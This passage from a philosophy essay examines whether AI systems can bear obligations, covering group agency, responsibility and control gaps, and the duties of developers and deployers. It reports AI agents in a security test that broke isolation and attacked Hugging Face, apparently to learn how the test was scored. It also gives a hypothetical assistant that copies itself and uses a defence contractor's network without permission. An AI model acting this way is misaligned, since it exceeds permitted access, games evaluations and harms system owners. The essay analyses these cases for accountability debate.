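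He regards group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, with people in place of electronics. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't exact. A firm consists of its members, so what it does depends on what they do, whereas engineers and users usually only cause an AI system to behave as it does. The comparison is closer if the members are themselves AI modules.

Suppose that an AI system decides who may see a set of medical data. Under its rules, it should allow access only if the patients have consented and the data are already public. Three modules examine the request:

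| | Have the patients consented? | Are the data public? | Allow access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Module B | Yes | No | No |
| Module C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers are inconsistent, even though each module's own answers are consistent. Two of the three modules accept that the patients consented, and two accept that the data are public. Together, these majority answers require granting access, but two modules reject it.

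The system needs a procedure to avoid this. It allows access if it takes a majority vote on each condition and works out the verdict from the results, but refuses if the modules vote only on the final verdict. Voting on each condition can even lead the system to do what every module opposes. If there were a third condition, that the purpose is lawful, and each module rejected a different one of the three, every condition would pass by two votes to one and the system would allow access.

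This is why List and Pettit deny that we can always infer a group's view on a question from its members' views on that question. List cites formal results showing that, to form rational views, a group may need its view on each issue to depend on more than what its members think about that issue.

Which result is the system's own decision depends on the procedure it uses. If it votes on the conditions, its decision is to allow access, and it can coherently explain that the patients consented and the data are public. If it counts final verdicts, its decision is to refuse, but it has no such explanation because its modules rejected access on different grounds. A log of the majority's answers in all three columns would show the system accepting both conditions but still refusing access. Someone challenging the refusal could fairly ask the system to give up one of the three answers.

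Having a decision of its own doesn't give the system an obligation. A vote counter is barely an agent, and each module's vote might be only a subpersonal process, like a nerve firing in a driver's foot. To have an obligation, the system would need to have goals and respond to the patients' interests. A tester could check for that response by changing one fact, such as by adding a letter in which the patients withdraw their consent, and seeing whether the whole system changes its decision. Even if the system passed this test, a module that had honestly voted against access would have done nothing wrong when the others outvoted it.

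The people who choose the procedure do have obligations about it. If each module independently answers each question correctly 90% of the time, then when both conditions hold, access is correctly allowed in about 94% of cases by voting on the conditions and about 91% by voting on the verdict. When only one condition holds, access is wrongly allowed in about 2.7% of cases by voting on the conditions and 2.3% by voting on the verdict. Designers who care most about privacy therefore have a reason to use a vote on the verdict, even though the refusals will be harder to explain.

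### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research organisation METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. According to METR, the main motive seems to have been to understand how the test was scored.

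Cooperation alone would not make the 700 agents a single group agent in List's sense. If they had a common plan that guided each agent's work and survived when individual agents dropped out, they may have resembled a firm. If each joined for its own purposes after seeing others join, they were more like people looting a shop. They could have sent many messages in either case. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* quotes the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's description of a view on which every simultaneous instance of a model is a separate candidate for selfhood. On that view, each agent might have had its own duty to stay out, whether or not the group had one.

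About 500 agents didn't take part, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the other 700 could also have stayed out. An argument that those 700 violated an obligation by joining therefore needs more support, because the same proportion fits very different facts about individual agents. Every agent may have had about a 58% chance of joining, or 700 may have had text in front of them that made joining practically certain while 500 had text that made it practically impossible. The agents also influenced one another, so an agent's chance of joining may have risen as others joined.

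In the first case, each participant was reasonably likely to stay out, but that may have been a matter of chance and not something the participant controlled. In the second, we can learn almost nothing about the participants from the abstainers' conduct, just as a sober driver's safe journey doesn't show that a drunk driver could have driven safely.

Agents that didn't take part in the attack didn't necessarily refuse to. Some may never have read about it, may have been busy with other work, or may have stopped running before they could join.

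The abstentions count against the claim that the test forced every agent to join. They would show much more if some agents had read the same messages as the participants and declined because the computers belonged to somebody else. If those agents shared the participants' policy, the policy could respond to that reason at least sometimes. Joining might then have been a mistake like Albert's on his maths test, where the right answer was available. Investigators could look for further evidence by rerunning a participant's text many times in a closed environment, with and without a statement that the owner had given permission.

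Abstaining may also not have been enough. An agent that understood what the others were doing and had a way to alert a person could have had a duty to warn someone, in addition to its duty not to attack.

### Responsibility gaps

If no agent or group of agents had the control that obligation requires, we have to ask which people had obligations. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines leave a responsibility gap. We normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does, but they can't predict the behaviour of a machine that keeps learning, so he thought holding them responsible would be unjust. He believed society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with the gap.

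Robert Sparrow reached a more restrictive conclusion about autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose a weapon chooses its own targets and kills soldiers who are surrendering. Sparrow thought it might be unfair to blame programmers who had warned of its limits, or an officer who couldn't control its choice. He also thought a machine can't be punished, because it can't suffer. Since he held that somebody must be responsible for deaths in war, he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. On this argument, if nobody could fairly be held responsible for a killing afterwards, there is an obligation not to send the weapon.

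List adapts a more exact definition from Johannes Himmelreich. There is a responsibility gap when three conditions hold:

1. Something that can act, but isn't a responsible agent, does something.
2. Nobody else is fully responsible for it.
3. A normal human who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

The database case probably doesn't meet the second condition. The company gave software that makes mistakes the power to delete live records, and one could see that this was risky without knowing which records it would delete. List himself thinks unpredictability alone doesn't absolve manufacturers and operators.

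Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, describes a harder case. A good care home uses robots to help residents stand up. The developers worked with physical therapists and experts on ageing to make the robots safe. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For no discernible reason, the combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, and it injures his shoulders and wrists, even though everyone involved seems to have been careful.

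Porter argues that Tom's injury is still attributable to people because they delegated the lifting to the robot. These people include the developers, those who approved the robot for this purpose, and whoever handed over the task in the home. She treats this as an exception to the usual requirements of control and knowledge. They are also to blame if they made that decision negligently, if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or if the purpose didn't justify exposing residents to it.

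We need no exception for obligation. The manager had no control over the robot's movements that afternoon, so if ought implies can, he had no duty to make it lift Tom gently then. But he did control whether to use robots, for which residents, and with how much supervision, and his obligations were about those choices. If he chose well, he may have violated no obligation, and Tom's injury was an accident, though the home should still help Tom.

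Another way to close the gap is to hold the machine responsible. Tigard (2021) argues in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* that some contemporary accounts of responsibility show how we might do this. Treating a robot as responsible could be useful if it led to better behaviour, but that wouldn't show that the robot had an obligation, just as scolding a toddler doesn't show that the toddler had one.

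### Control gaps

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that there are no responsibility gaps, because when an autonomous machine causes harm, either nobody deserves blame or somebody, such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator, deserves it indirectly. They think the real problem is a "control gap", where a machine may have causal control over what happens but lack the kind of control that would keep its risks morally acceptable. In their view, people ought not to build such machines.

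This moves the question from whom to blame after a harm to what people should do before it, when obligations can still guide them. It also applies when nothing has gone wrong yet. A company whose assistant has a 1% chance of deleting required records in each run has a reason to act today, even if it hasn't lost any records.

Whether the risk is acceptable depends on the company's setup as well as the model, so an assistant with the same policy could be acceptable in one company and reckless in another. If an engineer can restore complete backups in a minute, an occasional deletion may be only a nuisance, but without backups, one deletion could ruin a customer.

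### What developers and deployers owe

An output that the system couldn't control can still ground obligations for people, and each person's obligations depend on the part they played. According to List, humans can be responsible for an AI system's actions because they designed it, authorised it, or operated it knowingly and willingly. In the database case, the duties might be as follows.

| Role | Who has it | Before the deletion | After the deletion |
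|---|---|---|---|
| Designing | The developers of the model | Test how often it deletes records that people need, and tell customers | Look for the cause and warn other customers |
| Authorising | The managers who gave it access | Restrict its permissions and keep separate backups | Suspend its access, restore the records and inform the auditors |
| Operating | The employee who started the job | Give clear instructions and review the list of deletions | Report the loss at once |

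These duties must also be possible to fulfil. The employee can't retrain the model. The developers may not know that this customer has no backups, but they can ask, or make the software demand confirmation before a large deletion. Each role also includes duties to find things out, so not having been told is a poor excuse for someone who never asked.

An output can change what people ought to do. The first time an assistant deletes records because a table has an unusual name, its developers may have had no reason to expect it. Once they know, they ought to test other names. If nobody does, and the same thing happens a month later as a result, the second deletion involves a human failure that the first didn't, even though the assistant behaved the same way both times.

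Sometimes no individual could have prevented the harm. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet the courts didn't hold anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List, following Pettit, suggests that the company itself should have been held responsible. On this view, the company also had obligations before the sinking, because it could rewrite its safety procedures even though a deckhand couldn't. An AI company may be in the same position if the team that reads the logs can't change permissions and the team that sets permissions never sees the logs. The company then ought to connect the two teams, even if neither team could do so alone.

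List wants regulators to permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their designers have made them moral agents or an arrangement transfers liability to somebody else. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring moral agency is too onerous, given the technical difficulties, and that regulators can check a system's quality in other ways. It also argues that a transfer of liability can fill the gap only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. That seems right about responsibility, since an insurer that pays for storm damage under its contract didn't cause the storm or fail to prevent it. But compensation from somebody blameless is still much better than none for the person whose records are gone.

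### Legal duties for AI agents

A legislature can impose legal duties directly on an AI agent, as it already does on corporations, without deciding whether the agent is a moral agent. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that designers should build AI agents for high-stakes settings, such as government, to obey a broad set of laws and to refuse illegal instructions even from the people they work for. If an official told such an agent to search somebody's files without a required warrant, it would refuse, as a human assistant should.

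A legal duty of this kind gives everyone a standard for judging the agent's conduct. If the law requires a company's assistant to keep closed accounts for six years and the assistant deletes them after two, it has broken the law, even if it could not understand why anyone needs them. It might still have wronged nobody, because the moral obligation may have belonged entirely to the company. An agent can also treat people badly without breaking any law, for instance by pressing a lonely customer to buy things.

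Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, also defend duties and liabilities for AI agents on purely practical grounds that don't depend on consciousness. They think human liability won't be enough when agents make many decisions that no person reviews. But a sanction can deter only if it falls on the right agent, so the law needs its own way to decide who bears a duty.

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A user lets an assistant speed up her home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the others admits to authorising the connection. The authors distinguish two tasks. Thin identification connects each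 action to a human, such as the agent's owner. Thick identification picks out a lasting AI agent that has coherent goals and could be influenced by a penalty.

As a solution, Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued, and the law would recognise only actions that carried its secure digital certificate. Investigators could use the certificate to find the owners. Arbel and colleagues also expect coherent agents to emerge, because an AI manager that shared control with agents whose goals differed from its own would risk losing the money and computing power it needs. A-corps that chose their agents badly would tend to run out of resources.

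The prediction about coherent agents is speculative and assumes that AI managers would care about resources as described. An A-corp could also meet the conditions for a legal duty without meeting those for a moral obligation. Suppose an A-corp deletes customers' records whenever storing them costs more than the expected fine, and stops when a court doubles the fine. The legal duty works because the A-corp responds to penalties. But if the customers' losses would never have changed its decision, it lacks the responsiveness to moral reasons that an obligation to those customers would require.
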